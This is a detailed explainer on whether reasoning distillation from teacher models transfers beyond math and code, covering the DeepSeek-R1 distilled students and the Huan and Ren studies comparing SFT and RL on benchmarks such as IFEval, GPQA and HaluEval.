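# Does Distilled Reasoning Carry Over to New Domains?

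## What reasoning distillation is, and what counts as out of domain

Reasoning distillation teaches a language model to solve problems step by step by having it imitate a stronger model. The stronger model, called the teacher, works through a large set of problems in writing, and the weaker model, called the student, trains on that text. Most of the problems come from mathematics and programming, because a computer can easily check the answers. People then use the student for other tasks, such as answering chemistry questions or writing summaries in a set format, and expect it to refuse dangerous requests. Researchers disagreed through 2025 and 2026 about how the training affects these other uses. Nearly all their evidence comes from open models, which anyone can download, with up to a few tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It may not hold for the much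 larger models that companies sell access to.

The student imitates the teacher's reasoning trace, which is everything the teacher writes before its final answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) prints an example for a competition problem in which $S_n$ is the smallest possible value of a certain sum over $n$ positive numbers that add up to 17. The task is to find the $n$ that makes $S_n$ a whole number. The trace starts from a geometric picture, switches to calculus and reaches $S_n = \sqrt{n^4 + 289}$. It notes that this looks too simple and goes back over the steps, then finds $n = 12$ and confirms that this gives 145. A tidy, textbook-style solution follows the trace.

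### The recipe and its loss

The procedure has four steps.

1. Collect problems with answers that a program or another model can check.
2. Have the teacher write several traces for each problem.
3. Discard the traces that end in a wrong answer, and usually the unreadable ones too.
4. Fine-tune the student on what remains.

The last step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Take a problem $x$ and a teacher's trace $y$ made up of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, which are words or pieces of words. The loss for that example is

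$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the student, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the teacher's next token after reading the problem and the teacher's text so far. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, write the same quantity as the negative log-probability of the teacher's whole sequence. The two agree because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A token to which the student gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6, so the surprising tokens dominate.

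This loss rewards the student for predicting the teacher's trace word for word. It doesn't measure whether the answer is right, so correctness matters only if someone removes the bad traces beforehand. Each token of a false start that the teacher later abandons counts as much as each token of the solution. The loss also penalizes the student for not predicting the teacher's route, even if the student would have taken another that works. A student can predict the next line of a trace well by following the argument or by knowing the teacher's turns of phrase, and the loss doesn't distinguish between them. Much of the dispute about transfer is about which of the two a given student has learned.

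This kind of training is off-policy, meaning the student learns from text another model wrote. During training the student always continues the teacher's text, but in use it continues its own, including any errors, and may end up in situations that appear in no teacher trace. On-policy training uses text the student has just written. In reinforcement learning (RL), for example, the model makes its own attempts and training reinforces the ones that succeed. Distillation can also be on-policy if the teacher scores each token of the student's trace instead of supplying a trace to copy. The two approaches can be combined, and Ramesh and colleagues also tested a method that uses half fixed data and half student-written text.

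### The DeepSeek-R1 distilled models

The best-known case came in January 2025 from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. *Nature* published an account of the work that September, and Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* explains it for general readers. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1, a model of 671 billion parameters, largely by RL on problems with checkable answers. It then fine-tuned six smaller open models, of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on about 800,000 samples. The fine-tuning took two to three passes over the data and used no RL.

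The 32-billion-parameter student solved 72.6% of the problems on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. DeepSeek-AI also trained the same base model by RL alone, for more than 10,000 steps, and it solved 47.0%. Distillation therefore worked better than RL alone, at least at that size and with that amount of RL. These results changed how models are trained. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), many models now begin with SFT on filtered traces from existing models before moving on to RL.

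The smallest student's scores suggest that the gains may be uneven. This 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, but on graduate-level science questions it scored 33.8%, compared with GPT-4o's 49.9%. The published results for the six students cover math, coding and those science questions, but not instruction following or factual recall, although DeepSeek-AI tested the large model on both.

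The training set for these models included more than math and code, though people often speak as if the models had learned from those alone. The table below shows its make-up. The two columns of shares were calculated from the published counts and average lengths.

| Domain | Samples | Share of samples | Average tokens | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 395,285 | 49% | 6,094 | 56% |
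| Code | 211,129 | 26% | 7,436 | 36% |
| Science and engineering | 10,124 | 1% | 4,929 | 1% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 1% | 2,739 | 1% |
| General | 177,812 | 22% | 1,420 | 6% |
| All | 804,745 | | 5,355 | |

About a quarter of the samples are neither math nor code. The general part includes creative writing, open-ended questions and role-play. For the non-reasoning data, DeepSeek reused part of the tuning set of an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, and sometimes had that model write a short chain of thought before answering. The reasoning traces came from an intermediate checkpoint of R1. DeepSeek removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks, then kept only the correct ones.

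Someone who downloads one of these students and tests it on, say, formatting instructions can't tell whether a good score comes from the math traces or the 178,000 general samples. The general samples supply only about 6% of the tokens, though, so they account for a small share of the loss if all tokens are weighted equally. To find out what math traces do by themselves, researchers have to train their own students on those traces alone.

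Imitation had a poor reputation before R1. In May 2023 Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, most of them from conversations with ChatGPT. Crowd workers judged about 70% of the imitators' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. The imitators had picked up ChatGPT's confident, orderly style, but on tests of knowledge and coding they did no better than their base models and sometimes did worse. Narrow imitation worked far better. Training on about 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers about Wikipedia facts sharply raised accuracy on a test of such facts. Long reasoning traces reopened the question of whether broader imitation could work, because they contain the working as well as the final answer, researchers can filter them for correctness, and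 the gains appear in answers that a program can check. Still, the R1 students' results do not overturn the 2023 finding. The students started from better base models and trained on about 4.3 billion tokens, nearly thirty times as many, and DeepSeek tested them mostly on the subjects that filled the training set, so their training could fairly be called narrow imitation on a very large scale.

### Four kinds of distance

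"Out of domain" covers several different things in this literature, and results that seem to clash sometimes concern different ones.

A test problem can be an altered version of a training problem, in the same subject. If 17 is changed to 13 in the competition problem above, the same method leads to $n^2 = 84$, which has no whole-number solution. A student that has learned how such solutions usually end may give a whole number anyway.

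A test can also cover another subject that needs reasoning. One sample question in *DeepSeek-R1* gives the lifetimes of two quantum states and asks which energy difference would let an observer tell them apart. A student model trained on math traces must already know the physics, but the traces might teach it the habit of setting out the calculation and checking it.

Other tasks need little reasoning. One example is the question "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" A model that has not stored the answer, Michio Sugeno, will not find it by reasoning. Long training on math could still hurt performance on such tasks if it disturbs what the model had stored or teaches the model to reason its way from a correct first answer to a wrong one.

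Finally, there are norms, such as refusing to explain how to make explosives. The student may well be able to answer but should decline. Reasoning skill alone doesn't prevent harmful answers. DeepSeek-AI warns that when a user gets past R1's safeguards, better reasoning makes the harmful plans more workable.

These four are not ordered from near to far. A student could do well on the physics question and still fail the one with the altered 17. The distance also depends on the training set. Science questions are out of domain for a student trained only on math, but less clearly so for the R1 students, whose training data included 10,124 science and engineering samples.

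The benchmarks that recur in the experiments fall roughly into place as follows, for a student that has trained on math alone.

| Benchmark | What it asks of the model | Relation to math traces |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 competition problems of mixed difficulty | Same subject |
| AIME | Harder competition problems, new each year, with a number as the answer | Same subject |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming-contest problems, marked by running the code | Another subject |
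| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level multiple choice in biology, physics and chemistry | Another subject |
| MMLU-Pro | Difficult multiple choice across many fields, from business to science | Another subject, with much recall |
| SimpleQA | Short questions about obscure facts | Little reasoning |
| HaluEval, TruthfulQA | Whether the model avoids made-up or false claims | Little reasoning |
| IFEval | Instructions a program can check, such as "fewer than 4 sentences" | Little reasoning |
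| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Everyday open-ended requests, which another model judges | Little reasoning |
| HEx-PHI | Harmful requests that the model should refuse | Norm |

Most of the scores are percentages of correct answers. AIME has only thirty problems a year, so one lucky answer changes a single run's score by more than three percentage points. Careful groups therefore average over many runs (DeepSeek uses 64 per problem). HEx-PHI is usually scored by attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils, so a lower score is safer. The rate depends on which judge grades the replies and which grades count as a success. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4.1 to grade each reply for harmfulness and counts only the top grade, 5, as a successful attack.

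### Gaining an ability and keeping one

Suppose the same distillation raises one student's instruction-following score from 60% to 75% and lowers another's from 85% to 75%. The first student has improved at something it was not trained on, which is transfer, and the second has lost part of an ability it had, which is forgetting. Researchers need the scores from before distillation to tell the two apart.

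Whether an experiment can detect lost abilities or gained ones depends largely on the starting model. A base model has only been pretrained to predict text. An instruct model has been tuned further to hold a conversation, follow requests and refuse harmful ones. Experiments that start from an instruct model mostly test whether that tuning survives, since the model has more to lose than to gain. Those that start from a base model more often test whether math traces can add something the model never had. Ren and colleagues criticize earlier comparisons of SFT with RL because many studied retention, and many began from instruct models, where the effects of earlier tuning are hard to separate from those of the new training. They therefore use base models.

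The distinction between base and instruct students is blurred because base models also have abilities to lose. Qwen3-14B-Base, one of their students, scores 64.2% on IFEval before any fine-tuning, and *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) reports that SFT on math often makes this same model forget general abilities. The distinction is clearer for refusals. If an instruct model fulfils more harmful requests after distillation, the new training has damaged safeguards that its developers deliberately added. In a base model, the same rise shows only that the model has become more willing or more able to comply than it was after pretraining.

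Of the six models distilled from R1, five started as base models, including two already specialised in math, and the 70-billion-parameter one started as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The published comparison includes scores for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not for the models the six started from, so readers can't tell from it what any of the six gained or lost through distillation.

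## Math-only training of one model in two ways: the Huan study

In July 2025 Maggie Huan, Yuetai Li, Tuney Zheng and colleagues released *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, which reports student models' scores before and after training on math alone. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) had already published *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, whose title claim rested on experiments with synthetic tasks. Huan and colleagues asked whether the same pattern holds for ordinary math training, and in 2025 they concluded that it does. They revised the explanation for the version at the ICML 2026 machine learning conference.

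### The audit of released models

The team first tested more than 20 open reasoning models that were mostly other groups' work. They used twelve benchmarks in three groups:

- **Math:** MATH-500, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and OlympiadBench, which collects olympiad problems.
- **Other reasoning:** GPQA Diamond, LiveCodeBench, ACPBench (multiple-choice questions about planning) and HeadQA (exam questions for healthcare specialists).
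- **Non-reasoning:** IFEval, HaluEval, CoQA (a conversation of questions about a passage) and MC-TACO (common sense about time, such as how long an event usually lasts).

The published scores allow before-and-after comparisons of 15 tuned models, nine trained by SFT and six by RL. All nine SFT models improved at math, but each scored lower on average across the non-reasoning tasks. A reasoning version of Mistral-Small-24B scored 63.7% on AIME 2024, up from 8.3% before tuning, and 24.7% on IFEval, down from 81.8%. Most of the RL models held steady or improved on the non-reasoning tasks.

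However, seven of the nine SFT models started as instruct models, while all six RL models started as base models, whose scores had less room to fall. OpenThinker2-7B, an SFT model, fell from 80.0% to 47.7% on IFEval, while SimpleRL-7B, an RL model, rose from 47.4% to 48.4%. They finished within a point of each other, so nearly all the difference between the two changes comes from their starting scores. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 started from a math-specialised base model, and its IFEval score rose from 32.2% to 46.3%.

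The pattern has exceptions among both SFT and RL models. LIMO-32B, an SFT model built on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, went from 16.7% to 56.7% on AIME 2024 and lost only about three points on IFEval (79.1% to 75.9%). DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RL model, fell from 83.8% to 59.8% on IFEval and from 52.1% to 25.5% on HaluEval. The 83.8% looks suspicious because it puts a base model above its own instruct version, but the fall on HaluEval doesn't depend on it. Released models also differ in the problems they were trained on, their teachers and how long they were trained, so an audit can't isolate the effect of the training method.

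### One base model, two kinds of training

For the controlled test, Huan and colleagues assembled about 47,000 math problems from two existing collections and trained Qwen3-14B-Base on them in different ways.

Two of the students learned by SFT on responses from a teacher model, Qwen3-32B. One trained on responses from the teacher's "thinking" mode, which include a long reasoning trace, and the other on responses from its "non-thinking" mode, which give a shorter worked answer. For both, the team kept only the responses that ended in the correct answer.

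The team trained another copy of the base model with RL, using a common method called GRPO and no text from a teacher. The model writes 16 attempts at each problem, and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

The table gives all the scores, in percent.

| Benchmark | Base model | SFT, long traces | SFT, short answers | RL |
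|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 13.0 | 38.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 33.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
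| HaluEval | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |
| CoQA | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |

Long-trace SFT did almost as well as RL on AIME and graduate science questions. It quadrupled the AIME scores and added 13 points on GPQA Diamond, so the traces helped outside math too. But outside exam-style questions, the SFT model lost 27 points on IFEval and 33 on HaluEval, and got worse at programming. The RL model improved on every benchmark, though its gain on IFEval was less than a point.

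The students trained on the same problems, but their training differed in more than the method. SFT made one and a half passes over the data, or about 140 updates in batches of 512, which roughly matches the 140 steps of RL. If the RL batch also held 512 problems, the RL model learned from more than a million of its own attempts, while the SFT students trained on a teacher's response about 70,000 times, counting repeats. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, was fifty times higher for SFT. A different SFT schedule might have done less damage, since Ren and colleagues later found that scores outside math can fall and then recover as SFT continues. Still, 1.5 passes has become something of a convention. The experiments in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), which train Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on problems from the same source, also stop SFT after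 1.5 passes.

Another comparison suggests that narrow math data isn't the only cause of the losses. Huan and colleagues took General-Reasoner, a Qwen3-14B model that another group had trained by RL, and distilled an SFT counterpart. They used 232,000 examples from General-Reasoner's dataset, which includes chemistry and business as well as math. The SFT version still dropped to 31.7% on IFEval and 10.8% on HaluEval, compared with 72.0% and 55.7% for the RL version. On MC-TACO, however, both versions fell well below the base model's 67.7%, to 49.4% for SFT and 51.2% for RL.

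### The Transferability Index

To summarise such results in one number, Huan and colleagues defined a Transferability Index. For a group $g$ of $n$ benchmarks, take the relative change on each benchmark and average them:

$$\Delta_g = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( \frac{a_i}{b_i} - 1 \right)$$

Here $b_i$ is the score on benchmark $i$ before training and $a_i$ is the score after it. The index divides the change in a group outside math by the change in math:

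$$\mathrm{TI}_g = 100\% \times \frac{\Delta_g}{\Delta_{\text{math}}}$$

A positive index means that the other group improved along with math, and a negative one means that it got worse.

For the student with long traces, the relative changes on the non-reasoning tasks are −0.830 (CoQA), −0.436 (MC-TACO), −0.389 (IFEval) and −0.936 (HaluEval), so the mean is −0.648. On math they are +3.000 and +2.978 for the two AIME years, +0.407 for MATH-500 and −0.104 for OlympiadBench, with a mean of +1.570. Dividing gives

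$$\mathrm{TI}_{\text{non}} = \frac{-0.648}{1.570} \approx -41\%$$

For the student with short answers, the mean changes are −0.451 and +0.180, which gives −250%.

The short-answer student lost less on the non-reasoning tasks than the other student, 45% on average compared with 65%, but its transfer index was six times worse. The index measures the loss per unit of math gained, and the short-answer student barely improved at math. This could be useful for choosing between training methods, but it doesn't show how much of the model's original ability remains. A small gain in math can also inflate a positive index. The short-answer student's index for other reasoning is +741% because a large jump on ACPBench is divided by a tiny gain in math.

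The index can also be similar for models with very different outcomes. Averaged over the four non-reasoning tasks, LIMO-32B lost 8% and DAPO-Qwen-32B lost 32%, but both have an index slightly below zero because DAPO-Qwen-32B gained much more at math.

Relative changes can also mislead when the starting score is low. Llama3.1-8B-SimpleRL, one of the RL models in the audit, has a non-reasoning index of +76%. Its CoQA score rose from 0.2% to 0.7%, which counts as a 250% gain and outweighs all the other changes. Without CoQA, the model's average change is a loss of about 11%. The controlled RL run is affected less. Its index is +29%, but almost nine tenths of the total gain comes from CoQA, and the index would be about +5% on the other three non-reasoning benchmarks. The raw scores still clearly favour RL, but they are much stronger evidence that RL preserved the base model's abilities than that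 RL on math added to them.

### How much of the change is format

Some of the scores are hard to believe as measures of ability. HaluEval is a yes-or-no test of whether a text contains made-up content, so random guessing would be right about half the time. The long-trace student scored 2.3% and the base model 35.7%, both below chance. Even a model that guessed at random would score far above 2.3% if the scoring program could recognise its answers.

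ACPBench has the opposite problem. The base model scored 10.7% on multiple-choice questions, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. All three kinds of training raised the score to between 65% and 69%. The short-answer student did slightly better than the other two, although it had learned little math. If better reasoning had caused the jump, the models that improved more at math should have scored higher. More likely, the base model often failed to state a choice in the expected form, and any of the three kinds of training taught it to. On the other three reasoning benchmarks, the long-trace student's average change is about −1%, because losses in programming and healthcare cancelled its gain in science. The RL model's average change is +26%.

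The best evidence on format comes from Qwen3-14B, the released model that Qwen's developers had built on the same base. Its thinking can be switched on or off without any change to its parameters. Huan and colleagues tested it both ways:

| Benchmark | Qwen3-14B, thinking off | Qwen3-14B, thinking on | Long-trace SFT student |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 90.5 | 42.9 | 42.3 |
| HaluEval | 70.7 | 5.5 | 2.3 |
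| CoQA | 44.1 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| MC-TACO | 74.9 | 66.1 | 38.2 |

Turning on Qwen3-14B's thinking mode halves its IFEval score and reduces its HaluEval and CoQA scores to nearly zero. The model can't have forgotten anything, because the ability returns when the mode is turned off. The long-trace student scores almost the same on these three benchmarks as Qwen3-14B with thinking on, so its low scores may come largely from how the tests handle long reasoning.

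How the scoring programs found the answers therefore matters a great deal. The team used Evalchemy for MATH-500, AIME, GPQA Diamond, LiveCodeBench and IFEval, and the Language Model Evaluation Harness for the rest. The paper's description of the evaluation gives the sampling settings, but not the rule for picking an answer out of a long response or whether the trace was removed before IFEval's checks. Removing the trace could decide whether a response passes IFEval, because a response limited to fewer than four sentences will fail if the program also counts the sentences in the trace.

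The OlympiadBench result is also puzzling, because the long-trace student did slightly worse than the base model despite quadrupling its AIME score. The Harness can register gains from long reasoning on this benchmark, since OpenThinker2-7B rose from 29.6% to 39.1%. So either this student's answers were hard to parse, or it was failing to finish them.

Format probably doesn't explain all of the losses. The short-answer student had no long traces to imitate, yet its IFEval and HaluEval scores also fell sharply. Both SFT students got worse on LiveCodeBench, although Qwen3-14B scored much higher on it with thinking on (81.0%) than off (51.8%). On MC-TACO, the long-trace student scored 28 points below Qwen3-14B in thinking mode.

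One printed response shows both kinds of failure. The user asks for a resignation email and tells the model to first repeat the request word for word, with nothing before it. The long-trace student begins "Okay, so I need to write an email to my boss", which breaks the rule if the trace counts as part of the response. It then spends thousands of tokens going back and forth over the order of the request and the email, and the printed text ends before any email appears. Discarding the trace would remove the faulty opening, but the user would still have no email.

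### What moved inside the models

Huan and colleagues then looked for a mechanism, using two measurements of how far training had moved each model from its starting point.

The first measurement concerns hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes text. The team gave the model the same questions before and after training and recorded its hidden states. They reduced these to two dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most, and averaged the positions over the questions and layers to get one point for the original model and one for the trained model. The shift is the distance between the two points.

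| Model | Shift on math | Shift on other reasoning | Shift on non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, short answers | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 |
| SFT, long traces | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 |
| RL | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, thinking off | 40.4 | 13.9 | 129.8 |

RL moved the hidden states least in every group, which Huan and colleagues take as evidence that it preserves the model's general abilities, but the detailed results fit that interpretation poorly. On the non-reasoning tasks, the long-trace student shifted only slightly more than the RL model (38.2 against 36.9), although the student lost most of its scores there and the RL model improved. Qwen3-14B with thinking off shifted the most and had the best non-reasoning scores. Similarly, in the audit, S1.1-32B and LIMO-32B are both SFT models built on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and both shifted by 7.5 on non-reasoning tasks, but S1.1-32B lost 43%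 there and LIMO-32B lost 8%. A shift means that a model now processes the questions differently, but we can't tell from it whether the change is for the worse.

The second measurement compares the models' predictions for the next token. If $p$ is one model's distribution over possible tokens and $q$ the other's, the KL divergence is

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

where the sum runs over all tokens $v$. It is zero when the two models agree completely. On MATH-500 the divergence from the base model was 0.372 for the short-answer student and 0.084 for the RL model, and on IFEval it was 0.283 and 0.019. To get a feeling for the scale, imagine that the base model is split evenly between two words. With natural logarithms, training that moves the odds to 90:10 gives a divergence of 0.37, 70:30 gives 0.08, and 60:40 gives 0.02.

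The team also had each trained model write a response and then checked how the base model ranked each token. If the trained model's first choice was the base model's fifth, that token had shifted by four places. The average shift was 0.98 places for the RL model and 10.6 for the short-answer student.

On one algebra puzzle, 15 tokens had shifted in the RL model's response, compared with 390 in the SFT model's. Both models reached the right answer, but the SFT model reached it early and then kept looking for a mistake. Many of its shifted tokens were words typical of long reasoning traces, such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively". The same words were among its shifted tokens in the email task, so the SFT model had carried its teacher's style of solving math into a task that required no math.

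These token measurements help explain what the student learned, but they are weak evidence that drift from the base model caused the losses. SFT on a teacher's traces rewards the student for writing text that the base model was unlikely to produce, while RL reinforces responses the model could already produce. One could largely predict the larger divergence after SFT from the two procedures alone, whether or not the student lost anything valuable. To show that drift causes the losses, someone would have to change the drift and hold the rest fixed, for example by adding a penalty to SFT for moving away from the base model and checking whether the IFEval score still falls. The RL run stayed close to the base model without such a penalty, which the team had turned off.

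*How and Why LLMs Generalize* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that Huan co-wrote, found that SFT and RL had changed a comparable proportion of the parameters, which rules out the simple explanation that SFT merely alters more of the network. The paper also introduces a benchmark that tests five skills separately: calculation, listing cases, simulating a process, retrieving facts and catching errors. SFT students tended to improve sharply in one of these, often calculation or catching errors, and to fall below the base model in others, such as simulation. The RL models' profiles were more even.

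### From RL to on-policy training

The 2025 experiment varied both the source of the training text and how training used it. So RL might have protected the model's abilities because of how the reward works, or because the text came from the model itself.

The ICML version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* still finds that RL transfers better than SFT on a teacher's traces. But after further ablations (runs that vary one ingredient at a time), it identifies the key mechanism as on-policy training, which uses text the model itself generates, whether the training signal comes from RL or from supervised learning. The warning in the abstract narrowed accordingly, from "SFT-distilled data" in 2025 to "off-policy SFT-distilled data" in 2026.

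This is plausible because low-probability tokens contribute most of the SFT loss. A student's own correct solutions consist mostly of likely tokens, so training on them changes little besides which of its existing approaches it uses. A teacher's traces contain many tokens that are unlikely for the student, so training on them can be more disruptive, and many of those tokens are phrasing unrelated to whether the answer is right.

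The revision also matters for distillation, because a student learning from a teacher would always be at a disadvantage if the reward were essential. If the source of the text matters instead, a teacher can still help by grading what the student writes, which is called on-policy distillation. This method has its own complications. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), the teacher's relationship to the student affected transfer more than the subject of the training questions did.

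Even the more favourable results mostly show models keeping abilities they already had. Bai and colleagues found that math training transferred only weakly to non-reasoning tasks with both RL and SFT. In the controlled test, the RL model quadrupled its AIME 2024 score and followed instructions about as well as before.

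## Longer training, cleaner data and larger students: the Ren study

The students that lost so much in Huan and colleagues' experiment had gone through their training data only one and a half times, which Ren and colleagues suspected was too little. Their April 2026 study, since revised, repeats the math-only test and then varies the length of training, the data and the student in turn. They conclude that SFT on math traces can improve a model well outside math if the training is long enough, the solutions are good and the student is already capable.

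The training set had 20,480 problems from OpenR1-Math-220k, an open collection. The teacher was again Qwen3-32B with its thinking mode on. It generated several responses to each problem, a program checked the final answers, and the team kept one correct response per problem. In the standard run, the student went through the set eight times in batches of 256, for 80 updates per pass and 640 in all. The learning rate peaked at the value used in the 2025 experiment, then fell gradually towards zero.

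The main students were Qwen3-14B-Base (the same model as before), Qwen3-8B-Base and InternLM2.5-20B-Base, which comes from a different developer. The team also ran checks on smaller and older Qwen models, IBM's Granite-4.1-8B and Google's Gemma3-27B.

### Scores fall, then recover

When the team stopped training after one pass through the data, they saw declines like the earlier ones, though milder. The 14B student's AIME 2024 score rose from 14.7% to 44.3%, while its IFEval score fell from 64.2% to 54.3%. With a fifth of the learning rate, the declines were larger, and IFEval ended at 40.5%.

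The eight-pass run turned out differently. The team trained the 14B model three times with different random seeds and got these average scores, in percent:

| Updates | Passes | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 14.7 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 61.8 | 64.2 |
| 20 | ¼ | 24.3 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 40.8 | 35.6 |
| 40 | ½ | 39.1 | 38.6 | 40.3 | 69.5 | 45.4 |
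| 80 | 1 | 48.3 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 71.5 | 58.2 |
| 160 | 2 | 55.3 | 48.2 | 51.7 | 72.8 | 61.7 |
| 320 | 4 | 61.3 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 73.6 | 65.9 |
| 640 | 8 | 66.0 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 74.2 | 68.4 |

After only a quarter of a pass, the student has lost more than half of its programming score and nearly half of its IFEval score. Its programming score is back at the base model's level after half a pass and its science score after one, but instruction following takes about four passes to recover.

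Much of the dip seems to come from answers that never end. After 20 updates the average IFEval response was about 28,000 tokens long, close to the limit of 32,768, so the limit must have cut off many of them. The student also regained its IFEval score by training on more math traces. Those traces give no practice in, say, writing fewer than four sentences, so the student had probably not lost the ability to follow such instructions.

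The team saw the same dip and recovery with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher, and again when they trained on 20,480 programming problems instead of math problems. The student trained on programming reached 66.9% on LiveCodeBench and still scored 60.3% on AIME 2024.

However, recovery was much less common on IFEval than on the reasoning tests. Ren and colleagues give before-and-after scores for eleven base models trained for the full eight passes on the math traces. Nine of the eleven finished above their starting scores on both GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, but only five did so on IFEval. Granite-4.1-8B rose from 7.8% to 43.8% on LiveCodeBench but fell from 55.2% to 42.3% on IFEval. Most of the study's headline results come from the 14B Qwen model, which is one of the more favourable cases.

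### More updates or more repetition

Training for eight passes instead of one gives the student more updates and also shows it each trace repeatedly. To separate these two effects, the team held the number of updates at 640 and varied how the 14B student used them. The first row of this table is the one-pass run from above, and the last three rows come from that test.

| Training data | Updates | Examples seen, with repeats | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
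|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pass over 20k, batches of 256 | 80 | 20k | 44.3 | 44.6 | 54.3 |
| 1 pass over 20k, batches of 32 | 640 | 20k | 48.0 | 46.8 | 59.8 |
| 8 passes over 2.5k, batches of 32 | 640 | 20k | 61.7 | 59.9 | 63.4 |
| 8 passes over 20k, batches of 256 | 640 | 164k | 66.0 | 63.3 | 68.9 |

The first three students were each trained on about 20,000 examples, counting repeats. Making eight times as many updates during a single pass over the same data helped a little. Using only one eighth of the problems and repeating each eight times helped far more, adding about 13 points on both AIME and GPQA Diamond. This is surprising, since one would expect a model to learn more from new problems than from repeated ones.

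The extra gain in the last row may show that variety still helps, as Ren and colleagues suggest, but it could simply come from more training. The student in that row was trained on eight times as many examples as the one in the row above. It is also the only one of the four that finished above the base model's 64.2% on IFEval.

Kopiczko and colleagues independently reached the same result about repetition in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026). They report that, for a fixed number of updates, more passes over a small set of long traces work much better than fewer passes over a large one. This held for all the models, benchmarks and data sources they studied. They suggest using the student's accuracy at predicting the training tokens to decide when to stop. The best size for the set depends on the data and the model, and they know of no principled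 way to choose it in advance. They also cannot explain why memorizing a small set helps a model with problems it has not seen.

Too many passes over the data can harm the student. The team trained the 14B student for sixteen passes under three schedules. With a learning rate that fell gradually, as in the standard run, the scores mostly held or improved, and AIME reached 68.7%. With a constant rate, IFEval slipped to 60.9%, below the base model's score. With a constant rate twice as high, the student peaked early and then got worse at nearly everything. It ended at 37.0% on AIME, 30.9% on LiveCodeBench and 49.5% on IFEval, compared with 56.7%, 51.3% and 63.9% after four passes of the same run. In this setup, overtraining did serious damage only under an unusually aggressive schedule, whereas it was easy to stop too early. The dip doesn't depend on a falling learning rate, because IFEval dropped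 to about 40% early in the milder constant-rate run and then recovered.

### What the solutions contain

The team next kept the standard schedule and changed the data. One new set uses the same teacher responses with the reasoning traces deleted, leaving only the short write-up that follows each one. Another pairs the same problems with human-written solutions from NuminaMath, a public collection. These solutions are usually short and some skip steps. The last replaces the math with traces from Countdown, an arithmetic game. The table gives the results for two of the students.

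| Student and training data | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-14B**, before training | 77.8 | 14.7 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 61.8 | 64.2 |
| Long traces | 95.1 | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.4 | 68.9 |
| Write-ups only | 82.4 | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 69.1 | 71.7 |
| Human solutions | 74.8 | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 59.0 | 52.8 |
| Countdown traces | 91.5 | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 65.4 | 61.3 |
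| **InternLM2.5-20B**, before training | 53.7 | 1.7 | 17.6 | 20.9 | 34.3 | 51.1 |
| Long traces | 80.3 | 16.7 | 26.0 | 41.4 | 61.5 | 46.9 |
| Write-ups only | 57.9 | 5.0 | 17.9 | 35.7 | 48.3 | 52.6 |
| Human solutions | 45.7 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 29.3 | 38.9 | 39.1 |
| Countdown traces | 54.5 | 2.3 | 22.1 | 25.3 | 47.5 | 39.6 |

(One of the study's tables puts the 14B base model at 44.1% on GPQA Diamond instead of 41.8%.)

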